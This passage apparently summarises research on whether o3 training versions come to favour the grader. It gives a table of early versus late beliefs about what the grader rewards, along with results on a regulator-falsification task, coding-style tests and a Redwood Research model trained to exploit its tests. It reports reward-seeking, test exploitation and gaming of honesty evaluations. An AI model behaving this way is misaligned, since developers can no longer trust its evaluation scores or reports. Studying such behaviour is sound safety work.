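| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
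| Late | 87% | 9% |

A similar change appeared in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. Other tests covered harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between users, developers and a fictional European law changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two.

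To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to favour users, developers or graders. The method identified the right party in simple programming tasks, but in the three other evaluations the model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also used the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its tests, and measured an average shift of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

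The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results do not show how strongly the released model sought reward. They still give developers a reason to doubt good scores on honesty tests, because a reward-seeking model will pass whenever it predicts that the grader rewards honesty. More varied training may not remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards earns as much as one that pursues the goals its developers intended.
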